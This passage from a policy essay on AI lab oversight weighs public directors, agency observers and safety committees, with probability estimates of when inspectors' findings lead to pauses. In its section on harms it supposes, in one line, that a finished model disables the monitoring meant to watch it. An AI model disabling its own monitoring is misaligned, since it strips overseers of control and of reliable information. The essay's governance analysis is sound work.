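The design would work without a public director, because the inspectors would already have a route to the board. A director could still add a vote where it counts most. In the earlier calculation, a public director on a nine-member board had only about a 0.5% chance of casting the deciding vote. On a safety committee of three, two colleagues who each independently backed management nine times in ten would disagree much more often:

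2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

The chance is lower if the two usually side with the chief executive. But a single public director is still better placed on a safety committee that can act without the full board than on a large board.

The director could also compare the committee's written answer with what its members said in private. If they rejected the inspector's finding mainly because an investor expected the model by December, the director could attach a dissent saying so. The official would then know that the technical reasons in the answer were incomplete.

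A non-voting observer from the agency could do much of this. In a 2019 case involving Tibet Pharmaceuticals, a federal appeals court held that two board observers were not liable as directors under securities law, partly because they could not vote and did not owe stockholders the same loyalty as directors. An observer could therefore be loyal mainly to the agency, without the conflict that a public director faces.

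The senior inspector could be the observer, attending only while the committee discussed the inspectors' findings. That would be cheap and would let directors ask questions about the evidence. It would be better for the inspector to leave before the directors decided, because they might otherwise look to the inspector for approval, and the lab could later cite any sign of approval in its defence.

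### Where the combination could do harm

Suppose the committee promises better monitoring and the inspector accepts, but in June the finished model disables the new monitoring as well. The lab could blame the inspector for accepting the plan, while the agency could blame the committee for a bad plan. India's central bank wanted its nominees off bank boards partly because it had to judge decisions they had helped to make. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Blue Bell's directors also cited government inspections in their defence. The law could keep responsibility clear by stating that closing a finding never counts as approval of the run and that the lab remains liable for what its model does.

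The board's answers might also make officials too deferential. In an earlier example, a quarter of an inspector's recommendations for a pause led to an order. Suppose the safety committee itself orders a pause for 30% of findings and the official acts on a quarter of the rest. The total rises to about 48%. But a long, confident letter from a distinguished committee might make the official half as likely to act. If the committee itself also paused the run in only 10% of cases, the total would be:

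0.10 + 0.90 × 0.125 ≈ 21%

That is worse than using inspectors alone. If the official were half as likely to act, the committee would have to order a pause for at least one finding in seven to make up the difference. The agency could watch for this by publishing how often committees accept findings and how often the official overrules them.

Sharing information with directors creates other risks. The agency's best evidence may come from a rival lab, and even a short description could reveal how that lab trains its models. The agency could leave it out of the finding and show it only to the official, but the committee would then have to answer without knowing the strongest reason for concern. If a public director saw the agency's files, fellow directors might expect a warning about an order the agency was preparing.

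Engineers who talk to inspectors could also suffer. If only four people knew about a failed test, managers who read the finding could probably guess who had reported it. The inspector could wait until the logs supported the finding without the engineer's account, though in an urgent case that might take too long. Protection from dismissal would help, but after the dismissals at OpenAI some engineers would still hesitate to speak to an inspector whose reports went straight to the board.
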